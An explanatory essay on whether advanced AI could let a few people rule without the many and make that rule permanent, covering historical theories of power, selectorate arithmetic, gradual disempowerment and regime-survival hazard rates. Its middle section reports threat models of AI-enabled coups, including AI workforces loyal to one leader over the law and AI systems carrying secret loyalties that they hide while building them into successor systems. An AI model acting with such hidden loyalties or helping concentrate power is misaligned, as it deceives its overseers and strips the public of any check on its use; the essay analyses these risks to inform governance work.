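# Could Advanced AI Make Concentrated Power Permanent?

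## What is in dispute, and why rulers have needed other people

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the study of how societies should direct and restrain AI, debate whether advanced AI could make concentrated power permanent. The debate draws on the much older question in political theory of how a few people manage to rule very many. Most answers point to the ruler's helpers, the soldiers, officials, informers and taxpayers who cooperate for their own reasons and can stop cooperating.

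The argument is that a ruler, party, company or machine that decides centrally could dominate everyone who might oppose it if it had both better intelligence and greater force than all of them. If it also did not need the people on whom earlier rulers depended, nobody could remove it.

A central decision process is a single person, group, institution or AI system whose decisions bind everyone in its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton when that domain is the whole world, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Power concentration is a shift of control over force, wealth and information to a few people or organisations. An autocracy is a government in which free elections cannot remove the rulers. Totalitarianism is an autocracy that tries to control politics and all of social and private life. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches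 global problems and careers, says it is distinguished by the "complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

### Concentration, oppression and permanence

The argument contains three claims: that power will concentrate, that the result will be oppressive, and that nobody will be able to undo it. Any one of them can be true even if the other two are false.

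The early Roman Republic concentrated power on purpose. In an emergency it gave one man, the dictator, command for up to six months. In Livy's history, Cincinnatus beat the enemy and resigned the office on the sixteenth day. Slavery in the American South was oppression without a central decision process. State laws upheld it, but many thousands of separate owners coerced the people they enslaved, and it ended in 1865. Germany's 1949 constitution is an example of permanence that most people would call benign. Article 79 forbids any amendment that would abolish the principle of human dignity or the division of the country into states. This lock-in is a matter of degree, because a wholly new constitution could still abolish either one.

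The Khmer Rouge's power was concentrated and oppressive but not permanent. In its four years ruling Cambodia, it murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours. People in this debate worry most about power that is concentrated, oppressive and permanent. 80,000 Hours calls this stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A record of short-lived dictatorships is evidence against permanence, but it doesn't lessen the harm done in those four years in Cambodia. Confidence that a company or government means well is a reason to worry less about oppression, but only while people with the same intentions stay in charge. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated by Harry Kurz, 1942), the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie worried about even a kind master, because "it is always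 in his power to be cruel whenever he pleases".

### Why no ruler has governed alone

La Boétie wrote the essay around 1550, when he was still a law student. He was puzzled that a million people would put up with one man who was often weaker and more cowardly than they were. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body. The eyes that spy for him belong to his subjects, and so do the arms that beat them. La Boétie concluded that the subjects didn't need to fight him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, and the tyrant would fall under his own weight, like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

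Anyone who follows this advice alone goes to prison while the rest keep serving. La Boétie thought people serve partly out of habit, since those born under a tyrant take their condition for the natural one, but mostly for profit. In his account, five or six men have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand below those govern provinces and handle money. Favours, large or small, tie a hundred thousand and even millions more to the regime. The figures are rhetorical, but the mechanism is plausible. Each layer keeps the next in line in return for a share of the takings, so the ruler himself has to satisfy only a few people. Those few are also the people best placed to kill him. La Boétie thought the archers who guarded Roman emperors had killed them more often than they had saved them.

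David Hume gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that the governed always outnumber the governors, so force is on their side, and the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Hume meant two kinds of opinion. Opinion of interest is the belief that government benefits people in general, and that the present one does so about as well as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that certain people have a right to rule, or to the property they hold.

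Hume argued that fear and the hope of reward, which can make people obey whatever they believe about a tyrant's title to rule, work only for someone who already has authority. One man's bodily strength does not reach far, and a tyrant whom nobody yet obeyed would have nobody to carry out his threats. Any power beyond his own reach must rest "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others". The presumed opinion of others explains something missing from La Boétie's account. A man who despises the ruler will still obey if he expects his neighbours and the guards to obey, and they will obey for the same reason. A regime can therefore look solid while hardly anyone believes in it, and it can collapse quickly once people's expectations of one another change.

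Hume also conceded that the sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts". But such a ruler had to lead his mamelukes (the soldier caste that dominated medieval Egypt) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". On this account, a ruler can do without the consent of the unarmed majority, but no ruler has managed without the consent of the people who hold the weapons, a much smaller group than "the governed".

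Rulers have needed other people because no single person is strong or clever enough to rule the rest alone. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume observed that people are nearly equal in bodily force, and even in mental powers before education develops them. He inferred that only their own consent could at first have subjected them to any authority. Hume could treat this limit on individual power as fixed, but the argument about AI is that it may stop applying to whoever controls the machines, or may not apply to the machines themselves.

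### The dictator's two problems

Political scientists still use Hume's distinction between subjects and guards. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik divides a dictator's problems into two kinds. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and his allies, whom he needs because he rarely has the resources to control the majority alone. Svolik calls these allies the "ruling coalition" and defines them as those who, together with the dictator, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. A closely related term, "winning coalition", refers to the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied to stay in power.

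Bargains inside the coalition are fragile. No court or other independent authority can hold a dictator to his word, and either side can always try to settle a dispute by force. An ally can rely on a dictator's promise of wealth or office only to the extent that he and the other allies could overthrow the dictator. Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

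Both problems arise when a soldier must decide whether to fire on a crowd. In December 1989, after riots in Timişoara, Romania's communist ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial he and his wife were executed.

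Seven months earlier, in China, one general's refusal had much less effect. On 18 May 1989, Xu Qinxian's superiors ordered him, as commander of the 38th Group Army, to send 15,000 troops, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, into Beijing to enforce martial law against demonstrators. The transcript of his court-martial, in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), records his reasons. He had told his superiors that this was a mass political movement and called mainly for political means, and that if force was necessary, the police should be enough. In combat the lines are clear, he argued, but here soldiers and civilians, "good people and bad people", would be mixed together. He passed the order on to his army's political commissar but declined to take part himself. The deployment went ahead without him. *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused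 to Attack Tiananmen Square*, in The New York Times, reports that it culminated in the killing of hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June.

A ruler can quickly replace one commander who refuses an order, but not most of an army. The protection that conscience gives therefore depends on how many people share the same objection and whether each expects the others to act on it.

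Soldiers who obey can also threaten the ruler, because the weapons and organisation that let an army crush the opposition also let it act against the regime. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012), Svolik calls this a moral hazard, an economist's term for a situation in which someone can exploit a position of trust at the expense of whoever relies on him. A regime facing mass, organised and violent opposition cannot do without the military's size, labour-intensive nature and skill in large-scale violence, The American Prospect (2012) explained, and soldiers who gain a privileged position this way try to keep it. Egypt's army, for example, came to run a complex of commercial enterprises. Tunisia's president Ben Ali tried to avoid the problem by keeping his army small and underequipped, which made it less of a threat to him but also less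 able to protect him.

Svolik's work suggests that a ruler can need people without having to answer to them. He separates contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten a rebellion, from established autocrats, who have so much power that their allies cannot. Autocrats become established gradually. Allies who are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed let a small power grab pass, and after several of these they have lost the means to resist. After the purges, Stalin still needed millions of officials, soldiers and informers, but none of them could check him, and he ruled until a stroke killed him. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. Human helpers have therefore been an unreliable limit on rulers even without AI, although established autocrats are rare in Svolik's theory because allies usually resist in time.

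### Intelligence and coercion

The eyes and arms that La Boétie's ruler borrows correspond to the two resources of any central decision process, intelligence and coercive capacity. In this debate, intelligence means gathering information, predicting and planning. Coercive capacity is the ability to make people obey by force or the threat of it.

As already described, the people who carry out a ruler's coercion have limited it by refusing, demanding something in return, or taking power themselves. The people who supply his intelligence limit it less visibly. Informers and officials choose what to report, and those who depend on a ruler's favour have reasons to leave out what he would dislike. La Boétie's courtiers make poor informants because they have to watch the tyrant's words, intonation and glance, and accept his pleasure as their own. The general problem is called the dictator's dilemma: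 the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think.

A security service that does learn what people think can itself become a danger to the ruler. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models the relation between a ruler and the specialised agencies whose job is to stop opponents from organising. One of the two hazards in the model, called "politics", is that these agencies use their political influence to take more of the benefits of power for themselves, leaving less for the ruler.

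Machines might supply both resources instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its controllers, or people in general, intend.

The "or" in that last definition matters because a system aligned only with its controllers is like a soldier who never refuses an order. Anthropic makes the same comparison in the governing document for its Claude models. Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage. Writing such an instruction is easier than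 making sure that a model follows it, and a government with its own model might not want it to refuse.

### The views and the questions between them

Those who think AI would let a few people rule without the many accept Hume's account and add that machines could replace soldiers and officials. Dean Ball quotes Hume in making this case. His Strategic Futures team at OpenAI studies the concentration of power, and he writes there in his own name. The argument depends on a checkable historical claim, that rulers shared power because they needed people and shared less when they needed them less.

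Some also argue that such rule could last indefinitely. AI might remove the succession problem, the risk that a regime changes or falls when its leader dies or is replaced. The record of past regimes gives a starting point for judging this. It can be used to estimate the annual hazard, which is the chance that a regime that has survived so far will end within the next year. For rule to be permanent, AI would have to reduce that chance to nearly zero and keep it there.

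Some people disagree with both views and argue that central control undermines itself, because a ruler who silences everyone stops learning what is going on. The dispute is over whether better surveillance would solve this problem, known as the dictator's dilemma, and whether one central intelligence could replace knowledge now scattered among millions of people. Others expect technology to spread power, as rivals and ordinary citizens get the same tools. That dispute is over whether one group, with AI that obeys it, could get far enough ahead of everyone else to prevent this.

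Ball himself argues for a balance that avoids both a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions and one in which a single company or oligopoly controls the economy. People who share this view still have to explain what would maintain that balance if soldiers, officials and taxpayers no longer did.

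## The argument that AI would let a few people rule without the many

Dean Ball thinks AI could free a government from depending on its people for money as well as for labour. So far, taxes have paid for soldiers, police and officials, and people had to be willing to pay those taxes. A government that projected force with autonomous machines and drew its revenue from data centres would not need that willingness. Ball concludes that power might no longer require a "society-wide bargain", and that most people might have little or no say.

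Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Rulers have shared power, and held back in using it, mainly because they needed large numbers of people to fight, administer and pay taxes.
2. AI systems, and the machines they run, will be able to do this work at least as well and as cheaply as people.
3. The systems will obey whoever controls them.
4. A few people will control the systems that matter, and nobody else will have anything to match them.
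5. Those few will keep their advantage, and no law, habit or scruple will stop them.

If all five hold, a few people will rule without needing anyone else's consent.

All the premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Historians can investigate why rulers shared power. Claims about what AI will be able to do, whom it will obey and how many people will control it are forecasts, and present systems provide only partial evidence for them. The behaviour of people who no longer need anybody is the hardest to study, because no such people have ever existed. Without premise 5, the conclusion is only that a few people *could* rule this way, and most people who make the argument defend only that. The claim that such rule would be bad is a moral judgement, and nearly everyone in the debate shares it.

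Many AI safety researchers are working to make premise 3 true. A system that ignored its owners would ruin a would-be dictator's plans, although it might do something worse. The argument therefore gets stronger as researchers get better at making AI systems obey their owners.

### What changes when the winning coalition shrinks

The best-developed account of why rulers share is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every leader, elected or not, wants above all to stay in office. To do so, a leader needs the support of a winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could in principle join that coalition. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly half of it. In a one-party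 state, millions of people may be able to vote or join the party while the leader depends on a few hundred of them.

The leader spends part of the revenue he collects on private goods, such as cash, contracts and well-paid posts, which go only to the coalition, and part on public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everybody. He keeps whatever is left, and he stays in power as long as his supporters expect to do at least as well under him as under a rival.

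Suppose a ruler has a fixed budget of $1 billion and a selectorate of one million people. A rival promises to share out the whole budget in cash among his own coalition, which will be the same size as the ruler's. A supporter thinking of defecting has to ask whether he would be in it, because the rival could pick his people from anywhere in the selectorate. Write B for the budget, S for the selectorate and W for the winning coalition. The defector's share would be B/W and his chance of getting it W/S, so his expected gain is

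(B/W) × (W/S) = B/S = $1,000,

whatever the size of the coalition. The ruler has to give each supporter that much and no more. Suppose too that for $400 million he could provide water and courts that each resident, supporter or not, values at $1,000.

| Selectorate | Supporters needed | What each must receive | Cheapest way to provide it | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $1,000 | Public goods, $400 million | $600 million |
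| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | Cash, $10 million | $990 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $1,000 | Cash, $100,000 | $999.9 million |
| 10 | 5 | $100 million | Cash, $500 million | $500 million |

A ruler who needs half a million supporters would have to spend $500 million to pay them in cash, so he builds the $400 million waterworks instead, and people who never supported him get clean water too. Once he needs fewer than 400,000 supporters, cash is cheaper and everyone outside the coalition gets nothing, even though his character hasn't changed.

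The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which the ruler needs five supporters and only ten people could do the job. Each has an even chance of a $200 million share under the rival, so the ruler must hand over half the budget to keep them. Supporters cost less when they are easier to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the ratio of coalition to selectorate the loyalty norm. The smaller it is, the more a supporter risks by deserting. An AI system that let a ruler replace any official with any other, or with a copy of the system, would push his costs towards zero. One that left him dependent on a handful of specialists could make those specialists very powerful.

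This simplifies the book's argument, in which the rival can also offer public goods and revenue depends on how much people choose to work. Even a ruler with a tiny coalition has some reason to keep his subjects healthy and literate, since they produce what he takes. AI might shrink the coalition by replacing soldiers and officials. It might also remove the ruler's reason to look after his subjects by replacing workers, so that revenue no longer depends on the population.

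The statistical support for selectorate theory is disputed. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three coauthors, reported that governments with larger coalitions provided more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) objected that the book's measure of coalition size overlaps heavily with democracy, and that key results disappeared once the comparison controlled for democracy properly. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors retested the theory that year and reported that coalition size still had its own effect on many outcomes. All these data come from governments staffed by humans, so applying the theory to a ruler with almost no human supporters means extrapolating well beyond them.

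### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Anyone planning a coup today has to recruit people, any of whom might refuse or inform on him. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, allowing a very small group or even one person to take over an established democracy. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI. They have in mind systems that would surpass the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

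Davidson and colleagues write most about the danger of an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse him, with AI systems that put his orders above the law. They grant that armed forces will be careful with fully autonomous weapons, but they think competition between countries could easily rush them. He could begin with the civil service instead, where obedient systems could help him watch and censor people, spread propaganda and identify opponents until he had dismantled the checks on his office.

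Once a ruler had taken power, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. He could even replace the few people who had helped him, who would also be the best placed to kill him.

That gives a conspirator a good reason not to join. A colonel who knows the new ruler will have no use for him afterwards should refuse, or insist on keeping some control over the machines. But this protection works only if someone asks him to join. A government could bring in the same systems openly and legally, one purchase at a time, each for a respectable reason such as cost or speed. No colonel would then ever have to decide whether to join a coup. Svolik's established autocrats gained their position in a similar way, through steps that each seemed too small to resist.

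An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a spy who pretends to serve the law and the public while working for someone else. A spymaster has to recruit agents one at a time, but an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger of this kind, especially once they have replaced their staff with loyal AI. A chief executive could then have his AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would design later ones, without any other person knowing. While people still do and check much of this work, some of them might notice.

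The last of their three risk factors is exclusive access. If only a few officials in a company or government could use AI systems with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, they could build up their power until a coup became feasible. How worrying this is depends on how long a lead over rivals could last.

Each of the three dangers removes a different protection. With loyal workforces, no insider refuses to take part. With secret loyalties, no insider discovers the plot, and with exclusive access, no outsider is strong enough to resist. A plotter would not need all three. A president who already commands the army would have little use for secret loyalties, but a company executive without an army might have no other way to take power.

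Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives a similar account in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries about autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. He observes that autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people will be. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse these tools, followed by democracies with advanced AI, autocracies that host large data centres, and AI companies. Democracies have rules against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but Amodei worries that tools which need very few operators make such rules easier to get around.

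Amodei admits that it is awkward for him to include companies like his own. They have the data centres, the models, the expertise, and in some cases daily contact with huge numbers of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. In a CBS interview in September 2026, he said he worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and he suggested joint oversight by several elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) quotes the exchange and attacks it, arguing that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody has voted on that. His account of the danger could still be right, but the criticism raises a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent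 premise 4 from coming true, since the people who already control the leading systems are making many of the decisions about who else will.

### Whether rulers could really dispense with their helpers

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky accepts that autocrats would like to do all this. Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyalty over talent, and governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler could use AI to avoid this tradeoff, either by watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

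Some officials and state media executives have begun to talk about replacing people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and she was pleased that they need no salary and that the police will never search their homes. Such anchors also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, perhaps slightly more. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. So far these are statements of ambition, and reading the news is much easier than keeping order in a hostile city.

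Gunitsky objects that AI systems need people to run them. A ruler who got rid of his censors and policemen would still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, who could betray him as the old staff could. In this case, shown in the bottom row of the table, the ruler no longer depends on a million replaceable people but on a few who are very hard to replace, which gives them a strong bargaining position.

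Gunitsky limits this claim to the foreseeable future, and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues assume something close to that when they imagine a chief executive whose AI workforce builds its own successors. The dispute is therefore about when AI could take over the last few jobs. Even if Gunitsky is right for decades, a few dozen engineers could protect themselves without protecting anyone else. Like a palace guard, they might demand a large share of the regime's revenue and leave the public with nothing.

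Officials can also defend themselves before anyone replaces them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. Those bureaucrats could exert pressure because the state still needed them. The case suggests that a ruler can't easily automate a bureaucracy that sees the threat coming, but it is much weaker evidence about a bureaucracy that has already lost most of its work to machines.

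### Putting a number on it

Most people who write about AI and coups give no probability. An exception is the LessWrong user nonplus, whose post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

Power today is unequal but far more dispersed than that. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the world's three richest men have about $1 trillion between them, and nearly six billion people live where elections are not free and fair. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

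The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems obey their controllers. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen would lower the estimate to about 11.5%. If alignment failed, the future might still go very badly, but these 25 people would not control it.

Heads of government account for more than half of nonplus's total. Nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two routes. In one, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader make up only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Amodei makes much the same point about the legal position of companies. This is a good reason to think that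 a company acting alone would fail, but it doesn't apply when the government is the company's partner.

The author is open about how uncertain the numbers are. The ranges are wide, and the total combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model helps keep the author's guesses consistent with one another, but they are still guesses, and small changes in the inputs can change the result a great deal. If a route has four steps that must all succeed, and each has a 70% chance, the route has a 24% chance. At 60% per step it drops to 13%, and at 80% it rises to 41%. Few people could honestly claim to tell a 60% chance from an 80% one for an event that has never happened.

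*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) criticizes estimates of AI catastrophe in general. Its two writers, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about the environment. They want people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that only seem precise, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than the alarm suggests. They were not writing about nonplus's 23% estimate, and nonplus does some of what they ask for by listing separate routes and the main obstacle to each. The ranking of routes is probably more useful than the total, because anyone who disagrees that a president is a bigger danger than a chief executive has to say which obstacle nonplus misjudged. There is little to discuss with someone whose gut estimate of the total is 10% when nonplus's is 23%.

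### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that most people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power, through ordinary decisions to use AI where it does a job better or more cheaply. They describe two things that keep institutions serving people. One is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is less visible. Economies, states and cultures have needed people's participation to work, so they have had to suit people reasonably well.

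A state that lives on income tax, for example, does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and free enough to earn money. A state that relies on clerks and policemen has trouble enforcing laws that most of them find intolerable. Even a government that cares about nobody may therefore provide schools and show some restraint, because it would otherwise lose revenue and cooperation. When taxes come mostly from AI companies' profits and software does the clerks' work, the government no longer faces those losses. Citizens would still have the right to vote, but a government could ignore them with much less harm to itself.

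Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations at every level to face pressure to replace people with AI, and expect those that resist to lose out to those that don't. A manager who keeps a slower human team would lose business to one who doesn't, and a ministry that insists on human review would fall behind. They argue that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no one plots it and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

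In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI produces most of the wealth, states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. The title adapts the "resource curse", the idea that a government which lives on oil or minerals has little reason to invest in its citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then replace the staff above them, and continue upwards until few people are left, a process they call pyramid replacement.

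A government that cares only about money will educate children only if doing so raises more tax than it costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that educating a child costs $100,000 and raises the tax the child will pay over a lifetime by $150,000. The government gains $50,000 per child, so it builds the school. If AI can do most of what the educated adult would have done, and education therefore raises lifetime tax by only $20,000, the government loses $80,000 per child. It may be ten times richer than before and easily able to afford the school, but it no longer has a financial reason to build one. Anyone who argues that AI's enormous wealth will take care of everybody needs to give another reason why a government would share it, such as kindness, or fear of voters who can still punish a government that closes schools.

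The two works predict somewhat different outcomes. Drago and Laine describe powerful people who stop needing everyone else, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the people at the top may also lose control, since anyone who resists automation can be replaced, and nobody may end up ruling in any ordinary sense. That danger differs from a dictatorship, but it would still end rule by the many, and its early stages would look much the same to most citizens.

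Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, describes a version that does end with a few people in charge. In her December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe, until a handful of people control the world's important political decisions. Zershaaneh Qureshi, the interviewer, notes Hadshar's point that many people focus on deliberate power grabs and may miss gradual changes like these. Hadshar also warns that checks and balances evolved for events that move at human speed. A court that takes years to rule on a merger or an emergency order is a weak check if the matter is settled within weeks.

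There is some sign that power is already shifting towards AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, asked foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything else, but almost all thought that AI companies were gaining power relative to the public sector and that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. These are opinions and don't measure power directly. A government can also lose power to companies while its citizens keep their control over it, although it may then decide less than it used to.

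### Whether people would keep some leverage

One objection that Kulveit and colleagues consider is that new technology has usually made people better off overall, and AI should be no different. They reply that earlier machines still needed people to run them and to buy and organise what they made, which kept institutions tied to human welfare. Steam power destroyed many jobs, but it also gathered workers in factories and mines where a strike could stop a city. If AI replaces mental as well as physical work, displaced workers may have nowhere comparable to go. This reply depends entirely on premise 2, because the older pattern could hold if AI leaves a large class of work that only people can do.

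The other objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each remedy depends on something that is also weakening. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion, and each success will make them richer and further influence easier. This shows that resistance would be hard, and harder the later it starts, but it falls well short of showing that resistance must fail. Voters would still have jobs, savings and a majority for many years, and companies' interests differ. A firm that sells to consumers, for example, needs customers with money.

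Noah Smith, an economics writer, doubts that AI would make human work worthless. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that specialising is worthwhile even when someone else is better at everything. Suppose an hour of a machine's time produces $1,000 of medical research or $50 of tutoring, while an hour of a person's time produces no research and $30 of tutoring. The machine is the better tutor, but using it as one would lose $950 an hour, so people keep the tutoring jobs as long as machine time is scarce.

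Matthew Barnett explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) why this may not be very reassuring. Comparative advantage implies that people and machines can gain by trading with each other, but it doesn't keep wages above any particular level. If there are enough machines to do all the valuable research, additional machines will be used for tutoring, and human tutors' pay will fall towards the cost of running a machine. Smith himself accepts that people could lose out if AI competed with them for a scarce resource such as energy.

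Even if Smith is right about wages, workers could still lose political leverage. A strike costs a government the value of the work that stops. Tutors who produce $30 an hour in an economy where machines produce $1,000 can live quite well and still be unable to pressure the government by striking.

Pensioners are a harder case for the erosion argument. They mostly don't work, and few of them could fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Their influence comes from an institution, and they have kept it after leaving the workforce. Defenders of the argument can reply that most adults in these societies still work, that soldiers and officials expect to grow old themselves, and that a government that cancelled elections would lose the cooperation of all these people. The reply is plausible, but nobody can test it yet, because no country has had an electorate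 in which almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

Ownership might also replace work as a source of influence. If most people owned shares in the companies that ran AI, or had capable AI systems that obeyed them personally, they could hire advisers and lobbyists as good as anyone's. Premise 4 would then be false. But a share is a legal claim, and like other property it would depend on the courts and police whose independence is in question. A government that no longer needed shareholders' cooperation could tax their dividends or cancel their shares.

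Seizure can also follow erosion. A government that automates its tax office, police dispatch and army logistics to save money may intend no harm, but it removes the people whom a later president would have had to win over. The plotter described by Davidson and colleagues would inherit a state that already relied on automated systems that follow orders, and would only have to take control of those systems.

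## The argument that such rule could be made to last indefinitely

A ruler who needs nobody's consent can still lose power to a foreign army, a rival at court or his own death. Whether his rule could be permanent depends on the annual hazard, his regime's chance of ending within the next year. If the hazard h stays the same every year, the chance of lasting t years is

(1 − h)^t.

| Annual hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
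|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | Effectively zero |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Effectively zero |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | Effectively zero |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year has an even chance of ending within about 34 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, that annual risk would have to be about 29 times lower, and for a million years about 29,000 times lower. Halving the risk of overthrow therefore brings a dictator hardly any closer to permanent rule.

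The hazard is roughly the sum of the risks of foreign intervention, removal by insiders, popular revolt, and succession or drift in values, as long as each risk is small. Drift means that a new leader, or the old one with new opinions, stops wanting what the founders wanted. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought totalitarian states down.

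Suppose each of the four parts contributes half a percentage point to an annual hazard of 2%, and AI removes three of them. The regime then has a 61% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting a millennium. Anyone who argues for permanence therefore has to show that AI can bring all four parts close to zero.

### Succession and the view from outside

The economist Bryan Caplan set out much of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He concluded that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by accident, not by nature. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened because their successors chose to soften them. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers,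 Deng Xiaoping let farming become private in practice, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems were unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had considered only hard-liners for the top job.

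On this account, successors lost faith because they could compare their country with others. News of richer and happier societies leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see those societies in person. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and this probably helps for a few generations. But the regime then stops learning from the rest of the world and falls behind, perhaps so far that foreigners can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Milder autocracies barely face it because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living, so seeing life abroad does less damage to morale.

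Caplan's two explanations overlap more than he suggests. If officials lost faith because foreigners were visibly richer, poor economic performance did help end the system, though more slowly than food riots would have. A totalitarian regime whose machines made everyone rich might give its officials much less reason to envy foreigners. The evidence is also limited, since Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

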